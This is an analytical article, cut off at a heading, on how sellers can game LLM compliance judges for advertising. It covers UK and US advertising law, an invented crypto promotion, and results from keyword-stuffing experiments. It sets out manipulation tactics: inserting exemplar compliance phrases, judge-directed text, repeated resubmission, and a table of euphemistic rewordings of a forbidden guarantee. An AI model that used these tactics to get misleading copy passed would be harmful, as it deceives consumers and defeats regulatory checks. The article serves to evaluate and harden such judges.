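# How misleading advertising copy gets past LLM compliance judges, and how to prevent it

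## What a compliance judge decides and when it has been gamed

A compliance judge is a large language model (LLM) that receives a rule and a promotion and returns a verdict on whether the promotion complies. A promotion is any text, alone or with images, meant to sell a product or service, such as a post for an investment app, a listing in an online shop or a phone maker's web page. Firms can use a judge to check their copy before they publish it, and platforms and regulators can use one to check other people's copy. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) already does something similar. Its chief executive told a panel held by the law firm Lewis Silkin in September 2026 that the ASA uses AI tools to help monitor advertising.

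Sellers whose copy must pass a compliance judge have a reason to write for the judge. This can improve the advertisement, but it can also change the verdict while leaving customers with the same wrong idea as before. Telling these outcomes apart requires a definition of "misleading", and advertising law has several that largely agree.

### What the law means by misleading

Advertising standards contain both rules and principles. A compliance officer can check rules one by one, such as whether a promotion states the annual rate, prints the warning and names the firm, but has to evaluate the whole promotion against a principle such as "fair, clear and not misleading". *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) traces the distinction to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that rules apply all or nothing while principles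 carry comparative weight. A promotion can therefore be true in every sentence, carry every required disclaimer, and still mislead.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK and publishes its requirements in a Handbook. The central principle is one sentence, numbered COBS 4.2.1R, in *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications* (COBS is the Conduct of Business Sourcebook). It requires a firm to ensure that a communication or financial promotion is fair, clear and not misleading. In its glossary, the FCA uses this number for the *fair, clear and not misleading rule*, except for claims management, funeral plans and pensions dashboards, which have their own versions. The FCA calls it a rule and marks it with an R because it binds firms, but it is a principle in the sense used here.

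Sarkar's benchmark cites a different provision for the phrase, COBS 4.5A.3R, from the FCA's *COBS 4.5A Communicating with clients*. That section covers business under MiFID, the European regime for investment services that the UK carried into its own law. The provision requires the firm's name, a fair and prominent indication of risk wherever the text mentions benefits, risk wording in type at least as large as the predominant size, and one language throughout. For other retail promotions, the FCA's *COBS 4.5 Communicating with retail clients (non-MiFID provisions)* has a closely matching list at 4.5.2R. Applying either list takes some judgment, because both forbid firms to disguise, diminish or obscure important warnings, and somebody has to decide what counts as obscuring. The wrong citation probably has little effect on Sarkar's results, because the benchmark labels promotions by the broad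 standard. But a firm that pasted the text of 4.5A.3R into a judge's prompt would be wrong to believe it had covered the general duty.

UK firms must also meet the Consumer Duty. Its core is Principle 12 in the FCA's *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*, which requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. For advertisements and other communications, the FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires firms to support customers' understanding. Communications must meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make timely and properly informed decisions. The same provision, 2A.5.3R, repeats the words "clear, fair and not misleading", so the two standards overlap. Under the accompanying guidance, firms should avoid unnecessary disclaimers and avoid giving so much information that customers can no longer decide well. Adding caveats, even accurate ones,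 can therefore take a promotion further from the standard.

Outside finance, most non-broadcast advertising in the UK falls under a code that the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes and the ASA applies. According to CAP's *Misleading advertising*, the ASA considers the impression an advertisement creates as well as its specific claims, and rules on the likely effect on consumers, whatever the marketer intended. Rule 3.3 forbids omitting material information, and treats information as omitted if the consumer is unlikely to see or hear it. Under Rule 3.9, qualifications (the small print that limits a claim) may clarify the claim but must not mislead by contradicting it. The code allows obvious exaggeration that nobody would take literally.

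The American test is similar. The Federal Trade Commission set it out in a policy on deception (FTC, 1983) and later restated it (FTC, 2016). An advertisement is deceptive if it claims, omits or does something that would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the situation, and if the point is material, meaning it would probably change what the consumer does or decides about the product. The Commission looks at the advertisement's "net impression", including its format, and expects any qualifying information to be prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome a misleading impression. Under the 1983 policy, a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

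These standards all concern the overall impression an ordinary member of the audience takes from a promotion, including from what it implies and leaves out.

China's Advertising Law has a similar general prohibition. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists Articles 28, 56 and 60 as the law's measures against false advertising, and Article 28 covers misleading as well as false content. The law also bans specific claims, and these bans can settle a case that would need an overall assessment under UK rules. A compliance guide, PR Newswire's *China’s Advertising Law isn’t a Paper Tiger!*, treats a stated yield of "more than 10%" as a forbidden promise of investment returns. The FCA's guidance in COBS 4.2.4G allows a firm to quote a yield provided that the promotion gives a balanced impression of the short-term and long-term prospects. A compliance judge can therefore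 check Chinese copy for a promised return, but for UK copy it has to assess whether the promotion is balanced.

### Apple's "available now"

A decision by the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, shows how an ad's overall impression can mislead even when its disclaimer is accurate. Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 as part of the coming iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. The first features arrived in late October, image tools and the ChatGPT integration in December, and Priority Notifications at the end of March 2025. New functions for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, were still unavailable when the case closed in April 2025. Yet the Apple Intelligence web page carried the headline "Available Now" above descriptions of all these features.

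In the National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025), Apple defended its claims by pointing to a footnote, which led to a small disclosure at the bottom of the page. The disclosure accurately said that some features would come in software updates over the following months. Apple also pointed to press releases and a support page that listed which features had launched. The reviewers rejected the defence because the disclosures were neither conspicuous nor close to the claims, and because they contradicted the headline. Under the decision, if a product is only partly available, the main claim has to include that limit.

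Apple then changed the text on Siri. It placed a bold notice under each of the three claims about new functions that the feature was in development and would come with a future software update. The reviewers accepted this. Much the same information had previously been where few people would find it, and making it easy to see changed the overall impression. Apple said it disagreed with the findings on features that had since launched, but that it would follow the recommendations.

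The case also shows a difficulty for any judge that works from text alone. The decision depended on the size and position of the text on the page. In plain text, the headline, the footnote and the bold notice all look the same, so the judge can't take size or position into account unless somebody supplies that information separately.

### An invented promotion

Suppose that a firm called Larkmoor runs this advertisement on a social network:

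> Larkmoor Reserve is a calmer home for your savings. Today's rate is 9% a year. Ask for your money back in the app whenever you like. Thousands of people already have. Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest.

The slogan is ordinary puffery, and each factual sentence is true. Today's rate is 9%, but Larkmoor resets it every week, and over the past year it averaged 4%. Customers can ask for their money at any time, but Larkmoor may take 90 days to pay it. Thousands of people have asked. Larkmoor uses its customers' money to buy cryptoassets, which it lends to two trading companies. If either company fails, the customers bear the loss.

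The last sentence of the advertisement is a real risk warning, the short version that the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments* prescribes for cryptoassets when a platform's character limit leaves no room for the longer one. A program could confirm its presence by matching text, so the requirement is a good example of a rule. Under the same part of the Handbook, the warning is in addition to the firm's other duties to inform, so its presence does not settle whether the promotion is fair.

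The advertisement's overall impression is misleading. An ordinary reader comes away thinking that Larkmoor offers something like a savings account that pays 9% and returns money on request. The warning conflicts with that impression but doesn't correct it, because the text doesn't explain what Larkmoor does with the money, how the rate changes or how long a withdrawal takes.

### From promotion to verdict

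A compliance judge would handle Larkmoor's advertisement in roughly the following way.

Whoever runs the judge gives it a prompt containing the promotion, the text of the rule or principle, and often exemplars, which are sample phrases or cases of compliance and breach. In Sarkar's experiments, the main judge, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, received all three, including the full set of exemplars. Sarkar had divided each principle into four narrower concepts. For the Consumer Duty, these were appropriateness, fairness of fees, the customer's capacity for loss, and the firm's continuing duty, each with positive and negative exemplars. This gives the model more definite criteria than "good outcomes", but it also creates a set of phrases that count as good signs, and a seller who can guess them can write copy to match.

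The model then assesses the promotion using only the prompt and what it learned in training. It can't take into account that Larkmoor's rate averaged 4% unless the prompt includes that fact. It may still detect that the advertisement quotes a rate without explaining how the rate varies, or that "home for your savings" seems inconsistent with a warning of total loss. Assessing a principle from the copy alone mostly means looking for omissions and inconsistencies like these.

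The judge returns a verdict, a reason and a confidence. A compliance officer may find the written reason useful, but it is weak evidence of what produced the verdict. Sarkar objects that a judge's narrative cannot show which exemplar determined the decision or what would change if someone removed it. Sometimes the judge gives no usable verdict. Its output was malformed in between 7 and 16% of the ordinary scenarios, and Sarkar left those cases out of the accuracy figures. A live system has to handle such cases, and if it publishes whatever the judge fails to flag, it will treat every malformed output as a pass.

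The system decides whether to flag a promotion by comparing the judge's confidence with a threshold. If *s* is the judge's estimated probability that the promotion complies and *τ* is the threshold, the system flags the promotion when *s* is below *τ* and passes it otherwise. With *τ* at 0.5 and a score of 0.2, Larkmoor's advertisement is flagged, and a person reviews it or the platform holds it back. To get a pass, a seller has to raise the score by at least 0.3. The operator's choice of *τ* matters most for borderline promotions. Sarkar's benchmark includes ten borderline scenarios generated by a language model, and for every method tested, the share flagged crossed one half at a threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. With only ten cases, this is a rough check.

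A threshold of 0.5 means what it appears to mean only if the judge has good calibration, that is, if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Among promotions to which a well-calibrated judge assigns a 90% chance of compliance, about nine in ten do comply. The usual measure sorts the cases into bands by stated probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*o*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ|

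ECE stands for expected calibration error. The sum runs over the bands; *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in a band, *N* the total, *p*ᵦ the judge's average stated probability and *o*ᵦ the share of cases that complied. In Sarkar's tests the judge's raw confidences had an error of 0.22 to 0.27, which means they differed from the actual compliance rates by about 25 percentage points on average. Sarkar then used 20 labelled scenarios to fit a logistic curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and the error on the remaining scenarios fell to between 0.04 and 0.10. The curve is based on ordinary promotions, though, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for promotions written to raise the score.

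### When a changed verdict is a successful attack

A manipulation of the judge succeeds when three conditions hold together:

1. The original promotion is misleading, and the judge flags it.
2. The judge passes the altered version.
3. The altered version still misleads consumers.

If the judge had passed the original copy, it was already wrong, and the seller gained nothing by altering the copy. The second condition is easy to observe, but the third is the hardest to check. A test that leaves out the third will count honest corrections as attacks.

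Suppose Larkmoor drops the word "savings" and rewrites the line on the rate to read, "Today's rate is 9% a year. It changes weekly and averaged 4% over the past year." It adds directly below, in the same type, that it lends customers' money to two trading companies and may take 90 days to repay. The judge now changes its verdict and passes the advertisement. It is right to do so, because the disclosure tells the reader what the first version hid. The reviewers were likewise right to accept Apple's bold notices after they had rejected the footnote. Someone who logged only verdicts would wrongly record Larkmoor's rewrite as a success for the attacker.

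Now suppose Larkmoor keeps the original wording and adds a general assurance that it takes care to explain risks to customers. A reader learns nothing about the rate, the lending or the 90 days. If the judge passes this version, all three conditions hold.

Many alterations fall between these two. If 60% of readers misunderstand the first version of an advertisement and 35% misunderstand the second, the second is better, but it could still be deceptive under the American policy because 35% is surely a significant minority. A UK regulator who asks about the average consumer might judge the same figures differently. Anyone testing a judge therefore has to choose the legal standard and the audience before deciding which altered advertisements still mislead. Consumer surveys are the most direct evidence, and expert opinion is the common substitute. The National Advertising Division relies on its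 own expertise when it has no reliable evidence of how consumers read an advertisement.

The three conditions do not require intent. A copywriter who has never heard of the judge can write text that meets them all by accident, and the consumer is no better off than if it had been deliberate.

### Counting the errors

A compliance judge can make two kinds of error. It can pass a promotion that breaks the standard (a false pass) or flag one that meets it (a false alarm). The counts below are invented and start with 100 misleading and 100 compliant promotions. A seller then alters each misleading one, and a panel of consumers finds that 80 of the altered versions still mislead and 20 now inform readers properly.

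| Promotions | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading originals | 10 (false passes) | 90 | 100 |
| Compliant originals | 85 | 15 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Altered, still misleading | 55 (false passes) | 25 | 80 |
| Altered, no longer misleading | 18 | 2 (false alarms) | 20 |

On the originals, the judge passes 10% of misleading promotions and flags 15% of compliant ones. It classifies 175 of 200 correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, which looks respectable but can't be used to infer the results in the lower half of the table.

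The deception rate is the share of manipulated promotions that the judge gets wrong. Here, 55 false passes and 2 false alarms among 100 manipulated promotions give a rate of 57%. Counting both kinds of error matters when reading Sarkar's results, because keyword stuffing can also make a compliant promotion look like a breach.

The number of successful attacks differs from both the deception rate and a plain count of passes. The judge passed 73 altered promotions, and 18 of those passes were correct. Suppose that the judge had already passed the original versions of 8 of the other 55. That leaves 47 promotions that meet all three conditions, out of the 90 misleading originals that the judge had flagged, for a success rate of 52%. The same experiment can yield a headline figure of 73, 57 or 52%, depending on what the experimenter counts.

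The mix of promotions also matters, because real traffic rarely contains as many misleading promotions as compliant ones. If 1,000 unaltered promotions arrive and 40 of them mislead, a judge with the same error rates catches 36, lets 4 through and raises 144 false alarms, so four in five flags are wrong. The staff who review the flags will want a lower threshold for passing, which would let more misleading promotions through and reduce how much a promotion must be altered to pass.

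### Four routes to a false pass

A seller who wants Larkmoor's advertisement passed without making it honest has four broad options. The first is to add statements that sound like evidence of compliance without changing the substance, a form of keyword stuffing. Sarkar found that this cut the main judge's accuracy on Consumer Duty scenarios from 0.74 to 0.27. The second is to reword the claim evasively. The FCA restricts words such as "guaranteed", "protected" and "secure", so a seller may try to convey the same promise through euphemism, altered spelling, symbols or implication, so that readers still understand it but the judge does not flag it.

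Judge-directed text is meant to influence the model that reads the promotion. It doesn't inform the consumer, who may never notice it. In repeated rewriting, the seller submits a version, looks at the verdict, changes the copy and resubmits it until a version passes, all without needing to understand how the judge works. The version that passes may contain any of the other three tactics.

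## Inserting compliance statements into a misleading promotion

Principle-Bench, a benchmark of 168 invented cryptoasset promotions that Sarkar released in August 2026, seems to be the only direct measurement of keyword stuffing on promotions. The main judge's accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell sharply, but this result is based on only about 15 of the promotions, and some of the errors may have been false alarms.

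### How Sarkar built the test

Sarkar began with 22 short summaries of public FCA material, such as guidance, letters to chief executives about crypto promotions, and ombudsman decisions. An open-weight language model, gpt-oss:120b, turned the summaries into promotions. Each request specified a sales channel, a product, an audience and a target verdict (compliant or misleading), which then served as the correct answer. Sarkar told the model not to copy any exemplar word for word.

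The promotions fall into four sets, or splits:

- 100 originals, which no one has tampered with;
- 30 paraphrases, which share at most five content words with any exemplar and so catch judges that only match vocabulary;
- 28 stuffed promotions;
- 10 borderline cases.

For the stuffed set, Sarkar asked a model for 30 promotions that each included at least three exemplar phrases of the opposite kind but kept the same substance. A misleading promotion, for example, would get phrases from the list of good signs. The model refused two requests to fill misleading promotions with compliance language, which left 28 promotions.

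Before generating any promotions, Sarkar wrote a scoring rubric for each principle and stored both in a version-control system, under a tag that predates every label. Anyone can therefore check that Sarkar didn't adjust the criteria after seeing the results. This safeguard is unusual for a small project, but it doesn't show that the criteria were right or that an FCA supervisor would have applied them the same way.

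Sarkar ran six methods on the promotions. The main judge was gpt-oss:120b, the same model that had written them.

### The result and its margin of error

| Principle | Promotions | Judge's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, clear and not misleading | Original | 0.96 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Fair, clear and not misleading | Stuffed | 0.92 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Consumer Duty | Original | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
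| Consumer Duty | Stuffed | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.52 |

The intervals for the originals are Sarkar's. Those for the stuffed promotions use the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples, and depend on counts that Sarkar doesn't state. If the judge returned a verdict on all 28 stuffed promotions, only one split between the two principles gives both accuracies: 4 correct out of 15 for the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 for the other principle. This split also fits the design, which had 15 requests for each principle, with two of the 30 refused.

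The judge got 4 of 15 such promotions right, so its true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. With the uncertainty on the originals included, the drop in accuracy could be roughly 20 to 65 percentage points, compared with the headline figure of 47. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the principles, because a split as lopsided as 4 of 15 against 12 of 13 would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the judge were equally accurate on both stuffed sets. These calculations treat the promotions as independent, but they all come from one model and 22 summaries, so they probably resemble each other, and the real uncertainty is larger.

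### Why a factual assertion might work

Sarkar attributes this to the two principles having different kinds of exemplar. The good signs for the Consumer Duty included short factual assertions, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", and the judge gave these too much credit. The good signs for the other principle were general praise, such as "presents a fair picture", and their presence in a misleading promotion didn't affect the judge's assessment.

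Larkmoor's advertisement shows the difference. Suppose Larkmoor adds one sentence to the original version, just before the risk warning:

> Our clients can absorb a total loss.

The new sentence gives the reader no information about how the rate varies, where the money goes or how long a withdrawal takes. But capacity for loss is one of Sarkar's four concepts for the Consumer Duty, and a judge that looks for evidence on it now has a sentence that directly addresses it, which nothing else in the prompt contradicts.

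If Larkmoor had written "This advertisement presents a fair picture" instead, the judge could have compared the claim with the advertisement and noticed what was missing. The more useful distinction may be between claims about the copy, which a judge can check by reading the copy, and claims about Larkmoor's clients, which it has no way to check.

Regulators want evidence that no inserted sentence can supply. According to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules*, one aim of the rules is that firms sell cryptoassets only to consumers for whom they are appropriate and who can absorb the potential losses. A firm has to find this out by assessing its customers, and Larkmoor's sentence states the conclusion without showing that any assessment took place. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* includes giving risks equal prominence to benefits,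 and testing that customers properly understand the key messages, among its examples of good practice. Larkmoor could claim in its copy to have done such testing, but the claim would not be evidence that it had.

Sarkar's prompt for the judge may also have contributed. The stuffed promotions contained phrases from the list of exemplars in the judge's prompt, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", so the operator had in effect told the judge that those phrases are what compliance looks like. A seller who doesn't know the exemplars would have to guess. Sarkar didn't test guessed phrases, or a judge without exemplars, so the 0.27 applies to an attacker who knows the prompt.

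Sarkar also did not swap the phrases by putting factual assertions into the "fair, clear and not misleading" promotions and general praise into the others. Without that comparison, the effect of the phrase type can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the principles. The Consumer Duty, for example, concerns outcomes for customers, which are rarely clear from the copy alone, and the judge was already much less accurate on it before Sarkar inserted any phrases.

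### Unsupported assurances in other judging tasks

Experiments on other tasks make Sarkar's explanation more plausible. In the closest one, *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions, and attached notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. They compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference came from whether the note was true and not from its presence.

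False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it. The models also disputed false warnings far more often than false assurances. In a replication on seven other models, false assurances again shifted verdicts towards their claim more than false warnings did.

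In a preliminary experiment by Liu and Gao on 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, one model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When it received the same facts as a checklist of obligations, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. A compliance judge that goes through the Consumer Duty concept by concept might make the same mistake, although nobody has tested this.

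The comparison with promotions is imperfect. Liu and Gao's notes came from a tool that the operator supplied, which a model could reasonably trust more than a seller. But their models could have checked every note against the code, whereas a compliance judge usually has no way to check a statement about customers.

Even when judges have the evidence they need, they may not use it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied judges that check whether a cited technical standard is still in force. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included a line from an incomplete register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. The judges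 also caught fewer when the line stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. These are recent, strong models, so the weakness isn't limited to older or smaller ones. Here too, the misleading line came from the operator's side.

In a third experiment, reported in *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, together with the rule that applied. They then deleted the rule and asked again. Only about 5% of verdicts changed. The four general-purpose models were right 90 to 92% of the time with the rule, and their accuracy without it stayed within 4 points of that. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge applied the rule. The judge may have relied on features of the case that usually go with compliance, and keyword stuffing adds such features. Sadhu and colleagues caution that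 many of their cases were easy enough to decide without the rule, and that they inserted no misleading phrases.

Keyword stuffing has a longer history in search. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, asked nine models from 2023 and 2024 to rate how well passages answered a search query. Some passages were 100 random words with the query inserted. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these as perfectly relevant. The newer GPT-4o resisted the random passages well, but every model did worse when the query was inserted into a coherent passage on another subject. A promotion with an inserted compliance statement is more like the coherent passages, since the text around the statement is fluent and on the right subject.

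### A threshold in the wrong place

The judge seems to have had trouble with the Consumer Duty even before the compliance statements were inserted. In Sarkar's table, its accuracy on the original promotions was 0.74, but its AUC was 0.98.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a judge ranks promotions. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen compliant promotion higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than random, and 1 means every compliant promotion outranks every misleading one. Accuracy also depends on the threshold for passing a promotion. Suppose a judge scores three compliant promotions at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and three misleading ones at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Its AUC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it passes all six, so its accuracy is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 brings its accuracy to 100%.

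The judge's AUC of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.74 on the original promotions suggest the same kind of fault. Its scores separated misleading promotions from compliant ones, but its threshold was set in the wrong place. A better threshold would probably have raised its accuracy above 0.9.

Sarkar reports only accuracy for the stuffed promotions, so we can't tell whether a different threshold would catch them. The inserted phrases may have raised the misleading promotions' scores just past a badly placed threshold, in which case moving it would catch many of them again. Or the phrases may have raised those scores above the scores of honest promotions, and then no threshold would help. An AUC for the stuffed set would distinguish these cases.

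### False passes or false alarms

A seller gains only when the judge passes a misleading promotion, but the figure of 0.27 combines these false passes with false alarms, in which the judge flags a compliant promotion. Sarkar describes the stuffing as using "opposite-polarity" phrases, which implies that some compliant promotions were given phrases that sound like a breach. The results of three simpler methods suggest how many compliant promotions were changed this way.

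These methods use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each method scores a promotion by how much closer it is to the good exemplars than to the bad ones. On the originals, all three had an accuracy of exactly 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.67 under both principles. F1 combines how often a particular verdict is right with how many of the cases that deserve that verdict get it. A method that returns the same verdict every time would get these scores when half the promotions are compliant.

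These methods scored 0.67 (10 out of 15) on the Consumer Duty promotions with inserted compliance statements. Sarkar calls them the most robust because they can't treat the inserted statements as evidence. But a method that always gives the same verdict also scores 0.67 if two thirds of the promotions deserve that verdict. Flagging every promotion without reading it would be equally robust, and equally unable to tell misleading promotions from compliant ones. The score probably reflects the mix of promotions in the set, with 10 deserving one verdict and 5 deserving the other.

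The main judge's F1 on the original Consumer Duty promotions was 0.80. With an accuracy of 0.74 and an even mix, that is only possible if nearly all its errors were of one kind, and they were errors in favour of the same verdict that the embedding methods always gave. Sarkar doesn't say which verdict that was, which leaves two possibilities:

| Favoured verdict | Judge's errors on originals | Probable stuffed set | Judge's 11 errors on it |
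|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Passed about half of the misleading ones | 5 misleading, 10 compliant | 1 to 5 false passes, 6 to 10 false alarms |
| Flag | Flagged about half of the compliant ones | 10 misleading, 5 compliant | 6 to 10 false passes, 1 to 5 false alarms |

This reconstruction assumes that the embedding methods gave a single verdict across both sets. Sarkar's account, in which the judge credits the inserted statements and passes the promotion, supports the second row. Liu and Gao's finding that models question alarms more than assurances also supports it. The remark that the judge's confidence "over-promises" before correction favours the first row, since it sounds like a judge that passes too much.

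Inserting the compliance statements had a large effect in either case. A judge with the same leanings but unaffected by the inserted phrases would have got about 12 of the 15 right, while this one got 4. It is unclear how much of the effect would help a dishonest seller. If the first row is correct, the evidence for false passes comes from at most five promotions.

It's also unclear how many of the false passes are successful attacks, because an attack succeeds only if the judge flagged the promotion before the alteration. Sarkar reports accuracy for each set, but not the verdict on each promotion before and after stuffing.

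### What the second judge adds

Since gpt-oss:120b wrote the promotions and also judged them, the failure might be a quirk of how that model responds to its own writing. To check this, Sarkar ran a second judge from a different family, kimi-k2.6, and measured how often the two agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of promotions on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each passed promotions at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

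In an invented example, two judges review 15 promotions. The first passes 12 and the second passes 8; they both pass 7 and both flag 2. They agree on 9 of the 15, or 60%, but two judges with those pass rates would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17.

Agreement between Sarkar's two judges on the Consumer Duty promotions stuffed with compliance statements had a kappa of 0.16. Sarkar concludes that the weakness is in the model, not the promotions, because judges from different model families gave materially different verdicts on the same text.

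The judges do disagree, and whenever one passes a promotion that the other flags, one of them is right, but kappa doesn't show which. In the invented case, suppose the first judge is right on 4 of the 15, as gpt-oss:120b was. The second could then be right on as many as 10 or as few as 2, depending on how many of the 6 disagreements it got right. If it was right on 10, it largely resisted the stuffing, and the weakness is specific to the first judge. If it was right on only 2, either both judges failed or the labels are wrong. Sarkar reports the agreement between the judges but not the second judge's accuracy, which would have been more informative.

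Unclear promotions would also produce a low kappa. If three inserted phrases make it hard to say whether a promotion complies, competent judges will disagree about it, and human experts might too. There are signs of this in the results for the original promotions, where kappa was 0.85 for "fair, clear and not misleading" but only 0.49 for the Consumer Duty. The judges already disagreed considerably about what good outcomes require before the phrases were inserted.

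Kappa fell under the other principle too, from 0.85 to 0.57. The main judge made only one error there, so most of the new disagreements were probably the second judge's mistakes. General praise may do more harm than the main judge's 0.92 suggests, at least for some models.

High agreement with people would not have shown that a judge could resist stuffing, either. Alaofi and colleagues used kappa to compare models with human assessors, and found that some combinations of model and prompt agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, yet still accepted stuffed passages. Across all combinations, those with higher kappa tended to be harder to fool (the correlation between kappa and the size of the error was −0.68). That correlation is too weak for agreement on ordinary cases to replace a test with stuffed ones.

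### Whether the labels are right

Every accuracy figure in Principle-Bench depends on labels that Sarkar assigned alone. Sarkar acknowledges that no outside expert checked them. No consumers read the promotions either. The claim that a promotion still misleads after compliance statements are inserted therefore depends on Sarkar's rubric and on an instruction to the generating model to keep the substance unchanged.

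The inserted phrase "Client can absorb a total loss" sounds more like a note in an adviser's file than a line in an advertisement. In a real case, a supervisor could check the firm's records to see whether it was true. The benchmark promotions have no such records, so the judge has only the text. A judge that takes the text at face value could reasonably conclude that the capacity for loss is settled, while one that treats everything a seller writes as unproven would not. Sarkar's label assumes that the judge should treat the seller's statements as unproven. That is surely right for advertising, but nothing in the published description shows that the prompt told the judge to do so. Some of the judge's errors may therefore come from a misunderstanding about whose statements it should believe.

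The synthetic text could bias the results in either direction. A model asked to write a misleading promotion may make the fault more obvious than a professional copywriter would, which would explain the 0.96 on "fair, clear and not misleading". The model may also insert phrases clumsily, where a skilled seller could add them less noticeably.

Sarkar calls the failure "compliance theatre", where a firm games its assessor with the right phrases but leaves its practice unchanged, and says that legal scholarship warns of it. The paper gives no source for the term. On this kind of regulation, it cites the legal scholar Julia Black for the rise of principles-based financial regulation and its retreat after the financial crisis, and John Braithwaite for the argument that principles are needed where rules reach too far or not far enough. The worry is reasonable and predates language models, since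 a firm can also write soothing phrases for a human inspector. But an inspector can ask Larkmoor how it knows that its clients can absorb a total loss, which a judge that receives only the advertisement can't do. Nobody appears to have repeated Sarkar's experiment yet, with other labels or with real advertisements.

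## Making the prohibited claim without the prohibited words

Unlike keyword stuffing, which adds phrases that count in a promotion's favour, evasive wording removes phrases that count against it and relies on readers to infer the claim anyway. For example, if a rule forbids Larkmoor to say that it guarantees customers' savings, Larkmoor could remove the word "guarantee" but still lead readers to believe the savings are guaranteed, instead of dropping the claim.

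### Changing the form or changing the meaning

A misspelling, slang term or symbol changes only the form of a claim, so a judge that recognises the claim can apply the rule as usual. Euphemism, ambiguity, implication and omission change what the text literally says, so there is no disguised word to recover. Each line below is an invented substitute for "We guarantee your savings."

| Change | Larkmoor's version |
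|---|---|
| Misspelling | We garantee your savings. |
| Slang | Your savings are a dead cert. |
| Symbol | Your savings (next to a picture of a padlock) |
| Euphemism | Your savings can rest easy here. |
| Ambiguity | Your savings are covered. |
| Implication | Tired of worrying about your savings? Join Larkmoor. |
| Omission | No customer has ever lost a penny. |

The last line could be true and still mislead, because it leaves out that customers bear the loss if either of Larkmoor's two borrowers fails.

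A program that corrects spelling and looks up slang and symbols could deal with the first three lines. The other four are harder because the same wording might be harmless in another promotion. "Your savings are covered" is accurate for a bank with state-insured deposits. To assess it here, a judge has to know what Larkmoor sells and work out how readers would understand "covered".

### Why readers supply the missing claim

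The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be relevant and informative, and interpret what they hear accordingly. So readers of "Tired of worrying about your savings? Join Larkmoor" assume that Larkmoor mentioned the worry because joining would end it, although Larkmoor never says so.

The psychologist Richard Harris tested this in *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (1977) by having students listen to invented commercials that either stated a claim or only implied it, then judge whether statements about the products were true. The students largely treated the implied claims as if the commercials had stated them. Careful reading doesn't always prevent this. In *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims* (1995), Gita Johar found that more involved consumers could be easier to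 mislead with an incomplete comparison, such as "better returns", because they made the effort to fill in the missing half.

A compliance judge therefore has to draw roughly the same inferences as ordinary readers. It will pass misleading promotions if it draws fewer and flag harmless ones if it draws more.

*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a moderation system from the Chinese technology company Tencent, includes an advertisement that reasonable reviewers could disagree about. The advertisement promises the core formulas of six years of primary-school maths in 15 days and shows an admission ticket. The platform restricts tutoring advertisements that play on parents' anxiety about achievement. The system has one model argue that the advertisement breaks the policy and another argue that it complies, and a third decides. The case for a breach was that the ticket implied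 a shortcut to elite schools, while the case against was that the image was figurative and the advertisement made no explicit guarantee.

The deciding model found a breach, and one of its reasons was the "explicit use" of a guarantee of admission, but the headline contains no explicit guarantee. The verdict may well be right, but the model seems to have read an implied promise as an explicit one, and a firm could easily challenge that reason on appeal. Ji and colleagues remark more generally that models can identify overt violations but often miss sophisticated or deceptive ones.

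### The listings in EVADE

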